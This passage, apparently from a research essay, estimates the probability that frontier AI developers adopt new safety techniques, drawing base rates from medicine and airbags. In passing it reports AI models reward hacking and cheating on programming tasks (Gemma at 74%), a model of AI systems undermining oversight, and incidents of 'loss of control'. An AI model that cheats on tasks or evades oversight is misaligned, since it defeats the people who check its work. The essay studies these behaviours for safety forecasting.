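The 14% is even less suitable as a base rate, because almost all the losses behind it occur before the research reaches doctors. Green, Ottoson and colleagues (2009), in *Diffusion Theory and Knowledge Dissemination, Utilization, and Integration in Public Health*, trace these losses to four steps. Researchers never submit about 17% of their studies, journals don't publish 46% of those submitted, inconsistent indexing hides 35% of the published ones, and reviews and textbooks leave out half of the rest. That leaves 0.83 × 0.54 × 0.65 × 0.50, or about 14.6%. Balas and Boren estimated virtually no loss at the final step, in which doctors take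 up what the textbooks recommend.

The 14% is therefore roughly the share of completed studies that get into reviews and textbooks, not the share of recommended treatments that doctors adopt. The completed studies include some that found a treatment useless, and nobody should adopt those treatments. Some later articles change what the 14% is a share of. *Evidence-based intervention sustainability strategies*, for instance, gives it as the share of "evidence-based research outcomes" that reach real-world settings. That share would be close to what a forecaster needs, the chance that a technique is adopted if it works, but the original calculation doesn't support it.

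### The surgical safety checklist

The 19-item surgical checklist that the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008 is more informative because it is a single, well-studied measure. The surgical team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the number of sponges.

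Haynes, Gawande and colleagues published the main trial of the surgical checklist in January 2009. They followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals in eight countries, introduced the checklist, then followed another 3,955. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11.0% to 7.0%. *Surgical checklists* and many other articles quote these as relative reductions of 47% and 36%. The trial had no comparison hospitals, and its death rates correspond to only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after.

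Health authorities quickly pushed hospitals to use surgical checklists. According to *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery*, Britain's National Patient Safety Agency told every hospital in England and Wales to use the WHO checklist by February 2010, 13 months after the trial was published. Ontario made its hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist, and almost all reported figures close to 100%.

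Urbach and colleagues (2014) then compared operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist. The study covered 109,341 operations before adoption and 106,370 after, about 28 times as many as the 2009 trial. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so an effect as large as the 2009 trial's is very unlikely in Ontario.

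Lucian Leape, a surgeon who studied patient safety, argued in an editorial published with the Ontario study that staff probably hadn't really used the checklist. Pickering and colleagues saw similar lapses in five English hospitals whose policy was to use it. In the 294 operations they watched, teams attempted the check before the first cut 87% of the time, but the final check only 9% of the time.

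Ontario's hospitals may also have had less to gain, because their death rate was already less than half that in the 2009 trial. *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, which reports almost 30% lower odds of death at a Chilean hospital, suggests the checklist may help most where care hasn't yet reached a high standard. Or the 2009 trial may have exaggerated the effect, since staff knew researchers were watching them and the hospitals might have been improving anyway.

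Three months may also have been too short. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a Scottish study covering 2000 to 2014, in which deaths after surgery fell by 36.6% in relative terms, with no similar trend among other patients. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a national safety programme, so other measures may have caused some of the decline.

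The wider evidence on whether surgical checklists reduce deaths is mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study of 6,935 patients in which deaths barely changed (0.9% before the checklist, 1.0% after) while infections after bowel surgery fell by half. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* reports that use of an adapted checklist at a Brazilian heart hospital was associated with a 62% reduction in deaths. Such a comparison can exaggerate the benefit if teams skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die.

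Leape's explanation may be incomplete, but direct observation supports it. Some invented numbers illustrate how much it could account for. If a checklist cuts deaths by 20% when a team completes it, and teams complete it in 40% of operations but tick the form in all of them, deaths fall by 8% while the official rate of use is 100%. That is close to the 8.5% relative fall in Ontario.

*Coproduction of Research Questions and Research Evidence in Public Health* reports that, in a national sample of American middle schools, 82% had adopted a programme to prevent drug and alcohol abuse, but only 27% used one that research had shown to work. A forecaster who counts AI developers that report "a dangerous-capability evaluation" could similarly overestimate how many use one that research has shown to work.

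### Airbags

Airbags spread far more slowly than the checklist. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with them between 1974 and 1976, then withdrew the option, citing weak demand. In 1977 the US government ordered manufacturers to protect front-seat occupants automatically, with either airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year.

Regulators had expected manufacturers to meet the rule by putting airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 the manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, most of which people could detach and leave detached. The Reagan administration then cancelled the rule, partly because it doubted such belts would save many lives. In 1983 the Supreme Court wrote that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag" and overturned the cancellation.

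| Period | What happened | New US cars affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1976 | General Motors offered airbags as an option | Well under 1% |
| 1981 | Manufacturers planned for the 1977 rule | Airbags in about 1%, automatic belts in 99% |
| Model years 1987–1989 | A new rule phased in automatic protection of either kind | At least 10%, then 25%, then 40% |
| From September 1989 | The same rule applied in full | 100% with either kind |
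| From September 1997 | A 1991 law required airbags | 100% with airbags |

It therefore took about 23 years from the first cars sold with airbags until every new car had them. The manufacturers were partly right, because early airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, many of them children. But the US road safety agency estimates that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives by 2017, so the delay probably led to many deaths.

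Resistance also faded before the final deadline. Chrysler, whose chief executive had been a prominent opponent, began making driver airbags standard in 1988. By then, every manufacturer had to provide some automatic protection, and airbags had become a selling point. The EU's marking duty may have similarly made AI companies more willing to accept text watermarks.

Carmakers fitted electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, to many cars before US law required it. They fought airbags, but that case is famous because of their resistance, so it isn't representative of vehicle safety in general.

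### How far AI resembles these industries

Frontier AI has few developers, which should help techniques spread faster than they do in medicine. Green and colleagues attribute medicine's slow progress partly to research being centralised while the people who apply it are scattered. A new treatment has to reach many thousands of doctors, most of whom will never read the original paper. In AI, a handful of management teams make the decisions for products with hundreds of millions of users, and researchers at their companies often read a paper within days.

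Having few developers removes ignorance as an obstacle to adoption but does little about unwillingness. In the 1970s, a small number of companies made most American cars, and all of them knew about airbags but resisted adopting them widely. Having few developers should therefore noticeably raise the probability of adoption for techniques that take little money or effort to adopt, and hardly raise it at all for techniques that companies have a reason to resist. It also makes the adoption rate change in large steps, because a single refusal among six developers lowers it by 17 percentage points.

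Short product cycles give a company more chances to adopt a technique. If each release has a 10% chance of including it, the chance that a company uses it within a year is 10% with one release and 34% with four. The real gain is smaller, because a company that rejects a technique in March will often have the same reason to reject it in June. Frequent releases also make techniques easier to drop. An airbag usually stays in a car until the car is scrapped, whereas a developer can switch off a classifier in an afternoon. Short cycles should therefore raise the probability that a technique is used in production by a given date more than the probability that it becomes standard practice.

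Many AI safety researchers work at the company that adopts their method. Thomson and colleagues list positions for researchers inside health organisations among the conditions that can speed up adoption, so a technique invented at a developer should be more likely to be adopted. Employing the researchers probably also explains much of the difference between medicine's 17-year lag and the lags of −15 to 55 months for the AI training methods that reached products. A university group without contacts at a developer is unlikely to have the same advantage.

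Disagreement about what works should make developers less likely to adopt a safety technique. Thomson and colleagues expect quick adoption mainly for low-risk measures with strong evidence. Doctors still disagree about the surgical checklist after a study of more than 200,000 operations, even though they can count deaths. Developers trying to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened have much less evidence, so an executive can reject an expensive safeguard in good faith.

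Weak evidence doesn't always prevent adoption, however. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors widely gave lidocaine for 25 years to prevent complications after heart attacks, without evidence that it worked. It was easy to give and seemed sensible. Disagreement may therefore have less effect on how many techniques AI developers adopt than on whether they choose the ones that work best.

AI developers also face weaker outside pressure than hospitals or car manufacturers did. British authorities could order hospitals to use a particular checklist, and Congress could order car manufacturers to fit a particular device, whereas most AI rules so far require companies to disclose what they do. Customer demand will probably be weaker too. Few people bought airbags in the 1970s, even though an airbag protects the person who pays for it, and preventing an AI catastrophe would mostly benefit people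 who aren't the developer's customers.

The two cases suggest that adoption depends more on the kind of technique than on the industry. The checklist needed a sheet of paper and a few minutes, and authorities gave hospitals 13 months to introduce it. The airbag raised the price of every car and took 23 years. Because these cases differ so much, a single average for "other industries" would be a poor starting point for an AI technique. A cheap safeguard is better compared with the checklist, and an expensive one with the airbag. The comparison with the checklist should include the risk that people will tick the boxes without doing the checks.

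## Calculating a prior for a new proposal

A prior is the probability a forecaster starts from before studying a case in detail. For a new safety technique, forecasters can calculate one from how often developers adopted earlier techniques. They have to do this themselves because published estimates are hard to find. Greenblatt's figure of under 20% concerns one very demanding practice. Gan's model includes the share of computing power that companies devote to safety, but not the chance that they adopt a given technique.

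EleutherAI models a contest between AI systems that cooperate with oversight and systems that undermine it, and treats all monitors, filters and repairs as a single stock. In its central case, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25% of the AI labour that goes into building new AI. One way to bring this just below 10% would be to make detection and repair three to six times more effective than the model assumes. The model estimates how much protection developers need, but doesn't estimate how likely they are to use any particular form of it.

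### Stating the event

The prior is the probability that, within two years of a technique's publication, at least one frontier developer uses it on a released model and a public document confirms this. For new proposals, "frontier developer" means Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI.

Production use is the most practical level of adoption to forecast. Trial use is easy to reach and does little to reduce risk, while outsiders can rarely confirm that a technique has become standard practice. Requiring a public document makes the forecast slightly lower than the chance that a developer uses the technique, because some use stays secret. A two-year window gives each developer time for several releases.

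### Counting earlier techniques

The table combines the case histories. It leaves out testing by outsiders before a release, because no single publication marks when someone proposed it.

| Technique | Published | First known production use | Highest confirmed level | Confirmed at a second developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | June 2017 | January 2022 | Standard practice | Yes |
| Debate | May 2018 | None | Trial use | – |
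| Constitutional AI | December 2022 | March 2023 | Production use | Unknown |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | May 2023 | March 2023 | Production use | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | December 2023 | None | Trial use | – |
| Unlearning | March 2024 | None | Unknown | – |
| Text watermark (SynthID) | October 2024 | May 2024 | Production use | Yes |
| Deliberative alignment | December 2024 | December 2024 | Production use | Unknown |
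| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025 | Production use | Unknown |
| Monitoring of written reasoning | March 2025 | Date unclear | Production use | Yes |
| Interpretability in pre-release audits | March 2025 | September 2025 | Production use | Unknown |
| Filtering of training data | August 2025 | May 2024 | Production use | Unknown |
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | May 2025 | Production use | Unknown |
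| Embedded evaluators | September 2026 | October 2026 | Production use | Yes |

Of these 14 techniques, 13 reached at least trial use, 11 reached production use, and only RLHF clearly became standard practice. But 11 of 14, or 79%, is far too high a prior for a new proposal. Five of the techniques were already in released models when they were published, an advantage that a proposal nobody uses yet lacks. The table also includes no failures from 2025 or 2026, because people rarely document how companies ignored a recent paper.

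A fairer rule is to count only techniques that no released model used when they were published, and that were published by December 2024, so that developers have had two years to respond. Five techniques qualify: RLHF, debate, constitutional AI, weak-to-strong generalisation and unlearning. Only constitutional AI reached a product within two years, so the count is 1 of 5. Without the time limit it is 2 of 5, because RLHF reached a product after 55 months.

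At least four of the five techniques reached trial use within two years, but none is confirmed to have become standard practice in that time. Constitutional AI might have, but it saves Anthropic labour, so we don't know whether the company would keep using it if it were a burden.

### From a count to a probability

One success in five suggests a rate of 20%, but a second success would have doubled it. A beta distribution deals with such small numbers by assigning a weight to every possible adoption rate between 0 and 1. It has two settings, *a* and *b*, which work like imaginary successes and failures that the forecaster adds to the real ones. After *k* adoptions in *n* cases, the average is:

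*(a + k) / (a + b + n)*

With *a* = *b* = 1, every adoption rate is equally plausible at the start. If developers had adopted 4 of 10 techniques, the average would be (1 + 4) / (2 + 10) = 5/12, or about 0.42. The real count is 1 of 5, which gives an average of (1 + 1) / (2 + 5) = 2/7, or about 0.29.

The 90% interval for the underlying rate runs from 0.06 to 0.58. The real uncertainty is wider, because the formula assumes the five cases are independent, and OpenAI staff helped invent three of the techniques. If something about OpenAI in those years made it slow to use its own research, the count partly reflects how that one company worked.

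### Adjusting for the proposal's features

The probability of 0.29 applies when the forecaster knows only that a technique has been published. To account for the technique's features, the forecaster converts this probability to odds, multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. The likelihood ratio is the share of adopted techniques that have a feature divided by the share of other techniques that have it. If 60% of adopted techniques were cheap and improved the product, compared with 20% of the rest, the ratio would be 3.

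A base probability of 0.30 means odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. A ratio of 3 raises the odds to 1.29, which is a probability of about 0.56. A costly technique might have a ratio of 1/4, which lowers the odds to 0.11 and the probability to about 0.10.

These ratios are judgements, because the record has too few cases to measure them, but some evidence supports their direction. *We are not Future-ready* (2025) reports on interviews with AI developers in Europe about 19 ways to protect privacy. The developers knew most of the methods, but saw several advanced ones as too expensive, too slow or too damaging to a system's usefulness. This supports a ratio below 1 for techniques with these drawbacks, but it doesn't show how far below, because the interviewees weren't frontier developers and privacy differs from catastrophic risk. The Frontier Model Forum also says that developers choose different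 safeguards partly because some make a model less useful.

When a company is responding to outsiders, a technique's cost matters less and ease of checking matters more. In that situation, Redwood Research favours techniques that work even if the company has little interest in making them succeed. A forecaster could therefore give an expensive but easily checked technique a ratio above 1 while regulators are pressing for it, and below 1 otherwise.

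Forecasters can easily count the same advantage several times. Suppose a forecaster gives a technique likelihood ratios of 3 for needing few resources, 2 for improving the product and 2 for having an author who works at a developer. Multiplying these ratios raises a probability of 0.30 to 0.84. But company researchers tend to work on methods that need few resources and are useful to their employer, so the three features often occur together, and a single ratio of 3 or 4 would be safer.

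### Checking the estimate against a chain of stages

A forecaster can check the result by estimating the chance of each step towards adoption. Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the technique works on a frontier model, a 0.5 chance that a team then builds it into the company's systems, and a 0.4 chance that managers then approve it for a release. The chance of all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12.

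The later steps need separate estimates because agreement about a technique doesn't guarantee its use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) has a separate category for problems where companies fall short in implementation "despite apparent consensus".

The forecaster can also use the chain to check whether they have counted technical failure twice. The expected-value formula already has a separate term for the chance that a technique works, so the adoption probability to use with it here is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The base rate of 0.29 also reflects technical failure, since debate, weak-to-strong generalisation and unlearning all had serious flaws, so it is probably too low for a technique that already works well.

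Chains tend to give low answers. Six steps with a 0.8 chance each multiply to only 0.26, and a forecaster can always think of another step. A chain for one company also leaves out the others. If two companies each had an independent 0.12 chance of adopting the technique, the chance that at least one would is 0.23. When the chain and the odds give different answers, it helps to look for a missing route or an unnecessary step before settling on a figure between them.

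### Famous techniques and the ones nobody remembers

The 14 techniques in the table are all well known, partly because developers use them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gives a rough idea of the larger pool of proposed safety measures. It counts 97 entries for constrained and risk-averse reinforcement learning, 66 for circuit analysis (tracing how parts of a model produce its behaviour) and 20 for unlearning. Constrained reinforcement learning has almost five times as many entries as unlearning but no case history here.

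If there were four obscure techniques for every well-known one, and developers adopted only 5% of the obscure ones, the adoption rate for the whole pool would be (0.29 + 4 × 0.05) / 5, or about 0.10. This is a better starting point for a paper picked at random than for one with strong results that company researchers are already discussing.

Using a list that includes techniques whether or not anyone adopted them can reduce this bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes 17 kinds of technical safeguard, and says that interpretability and formal verification (mathematical proof that a model meets a safety condition) have had little use in production. According to the report and the case histories, at least seven of the 17 have been used in released products: data curation, RLHF, adversarial training, monitoring of users, content filters, monitoring of written reasoning,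 and watermarks or metadata. Counting the rest as failures gives (1 + 7) / (2 + 17), or about 0.42.

That is higher than 0.29, even though the list includes unpopular safeguards, because each kind of safeguard covers many methods. For example, data curation counts as a success even if developers use only one of twenty filters. The higher figure is therefore better for forecasting whether developers will adopt a broad approach than whether they will use a particular paper's version of it.

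Compiling a list before anyone knows the outcomes would be better still. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research from January 2026, could serve as one. It includes a way to filter training data token by token, and a study in which adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI during training reduced misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Someone could record every technique in such a digest and check two years later which ones developers had used. Researchers could score older lists now, such as *Current AI safety techniques*, which includes a suggestion that GPT-4 review each command from a future GPT-6 and pass suspicious ones to a slower check. They would still have trouble finding out what companies do in private.

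### Use that outsiders don't know about

Secrecy biases the count in the opposite direction, as Anthropic's late disclosure of inoculation prompting showed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody outside the companies knows how much they use AI to help people judge difficult answers when training their most advanced models. Debate is one such method.

A forecaster can account for secret adoption by assigning a probability of success to each unknown case. If debate, weak-to-strong generalisation and unlearning each had a 15% chance of reaching a product secretly within two years, the expected number of successes would rise from 1 to 1.45. The average would then be 2.45 / 7, or 0.35. This figure is better for estimating risk reduction, while 0.29 is better for predicting what public documents will show.

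### Developers that copy one another

Suppose five developers each have a 0.5 chance of adopting a technique. If they decide independently, the chance that all five adopt it is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, and the chance that at least one does is about 0.97. If they all follow the same leader, both chances are 0.5. Copying therefore raises the chance that all five adopt the technique and lowers the chance that at least one does.

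Most cases fall between these extremes, including that of embedded evaluators. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, appeared six days after Amodei's pledge. It links to posts by Amodei, Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which it treats as calls for such evaluators. Five leaders posting in the same week are clearly reacting to one another or to the same events. But by early December only Anthropic and OpenAI had announced evaluators, so companies copied one another's calls for evaluators more readily than they adopted the practice.

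If a forecaster gives equal weight to full independence and full copying, the chance that all five developers adopt the technique is (0.03 + 0.5) / 2, or about 0.27. That is nearly nine times the 0.03 chance under full independence, so the assumption about copying matters a great deal for any technique that works only if every developer uses it.

### Adoption that would have happened anyway

A funder wants to know how much research raises the chance of adoption. If developers have a 0.56 chance of using a technique after a paper on it appears, and would have had a 0.40 chance of inventing and using something equivalent without the paper, then the paper raises the chance by 0.16. The October 2025 papers on inoculation prompting can't have caused Anthropic to use it in May 2025, although earlier work by the same researchers may have helped, and the papers may still influence other companies.

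Techniques that improve a product are the most likely to spread, but outside support often helps them the least. If competition forced the leading companies to adopt RLHF, as *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues, someone who campaigned for it in 2022 would have seen nearly all of them adopt it but would have had very little effect on their decisions.

It can be hard to tell what would have happened anyway, even for a recent decision. Mowshowitz writes that no one was forcing OpenAI to bring in its four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says political pressure forced the company to act. California sued OpenAI in the same period, and the state's attorney general said about 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". Mowshowitz is right that no law required the assessors, but OpenAI had strong reasons to appoint someone. The assessors' advocacy may have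 influenced how much access they got more than whether OpenAI invited them.

### A cheap repair to inoculation prompting

In November 2026, Africa and Holmes published a repair that replaces the English training instruction with an invented word that users can't type. The prior is the probability that, by the end of November 2028, a public document will confirm that Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI has used such a word in training a released model.

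The base rate of 2/7 corresponds to odds of 0.4. The repair takes little computing power and improves a method that Anthropic already uses, which justifies multiplying the odds by about 3. However, the inventors work outside the frontier developers, and the repair has rivals. One rival deletes the bad behaviour instead of hiding it and leaves less of it behind, but on two of the three models tested it also preserved less of what the researchers wanted to keep. Halving the odds to account for the outside inventors and the rival repairs gives 0.4 × 3 × 0.5 = 0.6, or a probability of 0.38.

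The technical results are promising but uneven. After training on examples of reward hacking with a refined form of ordinary inoculation, Qwen, one of the three models, gave misaligned answers 14.7% of the time when someone typed the English instruction. With the repair, it did so 1.6% of the time. On a programming task, however, Gemma still cheated 74% of the time when asked to, compared with 80% after the ordinary method. Africa and Holmes fine-tuned models of about 30 billion parameters on fixed examples, whereas Anthropic also uses inoculation in reinforcement learning.

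In a chain of estimates for this proposal, the repair might have a 0.6 chance of working in reinforcement learning on a much larger model. If it works, there might be a 0.8 chance that a developer tries it, a 0.6 chance that the developer then prefers it to the rivals, and a 0.8 chance that the developer says so by the deadline. Multiplying these gives 0.23. A reasonable estimate between this and 0.38 is about 0.30. If a developer would have used an equally good repair anyway in a third of the cases where it adopts this one, the research itself adds about 0.20.

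### Embedded evaluators on the evaluators' terms

Anthropic and OpenAI have already brought in embedded evaluators, so the useful question is whether at least one of Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI will also give an outside evaluator embedded access by the end of 2027.

The base rate comes from the last column of the table. Excluding embedded evaluators, ten techniques are in production at one or more developers, and four of those have confirmed use at a second. Whether a second developer uses the other six is unknown. This gives 5/12 again, or 0.42. Outside pressure is unusually strong, because the White House accord sets a deadline for appointing an auditor and anyone can check whether a company has announced one. Applying a ratio of 4 for this pressure raises the probability to 0.74. The ratio is a judgement about a period soon after several serious incidents, and it would be too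 high if political attention faded. A company could also satisfy the accord by appointing an ordinary auditor who never gets embedded access.

Companies are much less likely to give evaluators good terms. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to use several organisations with relevant expertise, give them full editorial control, and let them describe their access and findings. It also wants evaluators to have no other significant business with the company. METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting these terms, but Anthropic also uses Accenture, which is a business partner, and OpenAI restricts what Transluce can publish.

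Neither of the first two companies clearly meets all the conditions. With equal starting weights on meeting and not meeting them, 0 of 2 gives the next company a (1 + 0) / (2 + 2) = 0.25 chance of meeting them. The chance that another company embeds an evaluator on these terms is then 0.74 × 0.25, or about 0.19. The 0.74 alone includes arrangements that many of the letter's signatories might not accept.

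### A safety case that can delay a model for a year

The most demanding of the three proposals is that a company should hold back a model until it can make a convincing safety case, even if this takes a year. The prior is the probability that Anthropic, Google, Meta or OpenAI will delay a frontier model by at least twelve months for this reason before the end of November 2028.

No developer on record has accepted a delay of close to a year. Anthropic accepted one of at least six weeks in 2026, after a summer of incidents. An odds ratio of 1/10 seems reasonable for a delay about nine times as long, and it lowers the base probability of 0.29 to about 0.04. Multiplying the probabilities of the necessary steps gives a similar answer. If there is a 0.2 chance that a company commits to a clear standard in advance, a 0.7 chance that its model then fails the standard, and a 0.15 chance that the company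 then waits a year instead of revising the standard, the product is about 0.02. A prior of 0.03 is between the two estimates.

A law could cause the same delay. If a suitable law had a 0.05 chance of passing by the deadline, and a 0.8 chance of then holding back at least one model for a year, it would add about 0.04. The total would be 0.07, most of it from legislation. Advocates of safety cases may then achieve more by working on legislation than by persuading companies, although the 0.05 is only a guess.

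A proposal that is unlikely to be adopted could still be worth pursuing because of its benefit. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) builds on an example by the AI Futures Project, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk, the government sets a cap, and the lead over a rival allows about a year of delay. These measures reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan also considers a world in which the initial risk is only 25%, where the same measures reduce it to 10%. These figures assume rules for every company, so they apply only to the legal route. With a 0.04 chance of adoption, the expected reduction is 1.4 percentage points in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The estimated reductions are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on measurements.

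### Whether the record is too small and too old

One could reasonably argue that five techniques from 2017 to 2024 tell us almost nothing about adoption in 2028. The industry has changed a lot in that time. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted in its November update that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled, although companies often applied safeguards inconsistently. Binding laws and serious incidents followed in 2026.

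Change could also become much faster. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*' model of the AI Futures Project's 18-month scenario, AI makes half of its progress towards outperforming top experts in the last three months. A two-year forecast would then be nearly useless, because a technique adopted in the twentieth month would be too late. AI systems might speed up adoption by doing the engineering themselves, or developers might have no time to test anything new.

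A forecaster who considers the past only half as relevant can count each old case as half a case. The average becomes (1 + 0.5) / (2 + 2.5), or 0.33, which is closer to the 0.5 that the formula gives without any data. The table shows the results of this and other choices. It uses the same ratios as before (1.5 for the cheap repair and 1/10 for a voluntary delay of a year) and leaves out the adjustment for stages.

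| How the forecaster sets the base | Base | Cheap repair | Year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical start (*a* = 1, *b* = 3), 1 of 5 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Neutral start (*a* = *b* = 1), 1 of 5 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| Each past case counts as half | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Allowance for secret use | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| The 17 kinds of safeguard | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| No time limit, 2 of 5 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
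| Three later techniques added, 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| All 14 techniques, 11 of 14 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.23 |

The three later techniques are constitutional classifiers, interpretability audits and embedded evaluators, which developers first used after publication. Adding them brings back the bias towards recent successes, so 0.50 is near the top of the reasonable range. The last row also includes techniques that were already in products when they were published, so it is unsuitable as a prior for a new idea.

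Without the last row, the estimate for the repair ranges from 0.30 to 0.60, so two decimal places imply far more precision than it has. The likelihood ratio matters about as much as the base. With a neutral start, changing the repair's ratio from 0.75 to 3 raises the estimate from 0.23 to 0.55. But the repair's estimate is higher than the year-long delay's in every row, usually by a factor of seven or more. The method is therefore better at ranking proposals that place very different burdens on the developer than at separating similar ones.

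The calculation is useful even when its result is uncertain, because critics can see which assumption they reject. Similarly, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had difficulty quantifying their confidence in an argument that a model couldn't help with cyberattacks, but the attempt led to improvements in the argument.

New cases will also change the base noticeably. If a sixth eligible technique reached a product within two years, the neutral average would rise from 0.29 to 3/8, or 0.38. If it didn't, the average would fall to 0.25. Techniques published in 2025 will start to reach the two-year mark in January 2027, but including them will only correct the count if someone tracks the techniques that developers ignored.
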